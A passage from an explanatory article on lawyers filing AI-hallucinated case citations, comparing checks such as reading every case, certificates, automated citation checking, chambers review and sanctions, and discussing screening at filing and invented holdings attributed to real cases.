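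Most lawyers probably do not make this calculation, and someone who believes the citations are real sees no risk to weigh. Reeves had a firm policy, repeated warnings and access to the best legal databases, and still did not check the citations. Sanctions can protect other courts even when they fail to deter. Manasco's order to notify every judge and opponent gave them a reason to check the three lawyers' work.

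### How the checks compare

The table below compares what each check can catch if people carry it out properly. The figures for automated checking are GPT-5's results in the Princeton test.

| Check | Invented case or mismatched name | Invented quotation | Invented holding | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filer reads every case | Yes | Yes | Usually | Filer or client |
| Certificate | Only if the signer checks | Only if the signer checks | Unclear under Florida's wording | Filer, then the court that enforces it |
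| Copy or link from an independent source | Yes | If someone searches the text | If someone reads the case | Filer, especially one without a paid database |
| Automated checking | 100 percent | 95 percent | 83 percent | Whoever runs it and reviews the flags |
| Printed cases and second review in chambers | Yes | Likely | If the reviewer reads closely | Court |
| Judge writes the order | Stops direct copying from a draft order | Same | Same | Court |
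| Sanctions | Only by deterring later filers | Same | Same | Offender, but also the court and opponent |

Reading every cited case is the only check that deals well with all three kinds of error before anyone else has to spend money. The filers in these cases skipped it, and courts cannot easily tell whether someone has done it. A copy of the case or a link to it provides some evidence, because the filer at least has to find the case.

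Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. A filing system that looked up each citation and prompted the filer to explain any it could not find could stop most invented cases before an opponent or judge spent time on them. The court would pay for the software, and the filer would have to resolve any doubt about a citation. A filer who cites a real but obscure case should be able to submit a copy. Otherwise, gaps in free databases would mainly hurt people who cannot afford better ones.

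This screening would do little about invented holdings, which may be a growing part of the problem. Elrod observed in *Fletcher* that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Software that only confirms that a case exists would pass those citations, and an opponent or judge who mistook that for a full check might read the case less carefully.
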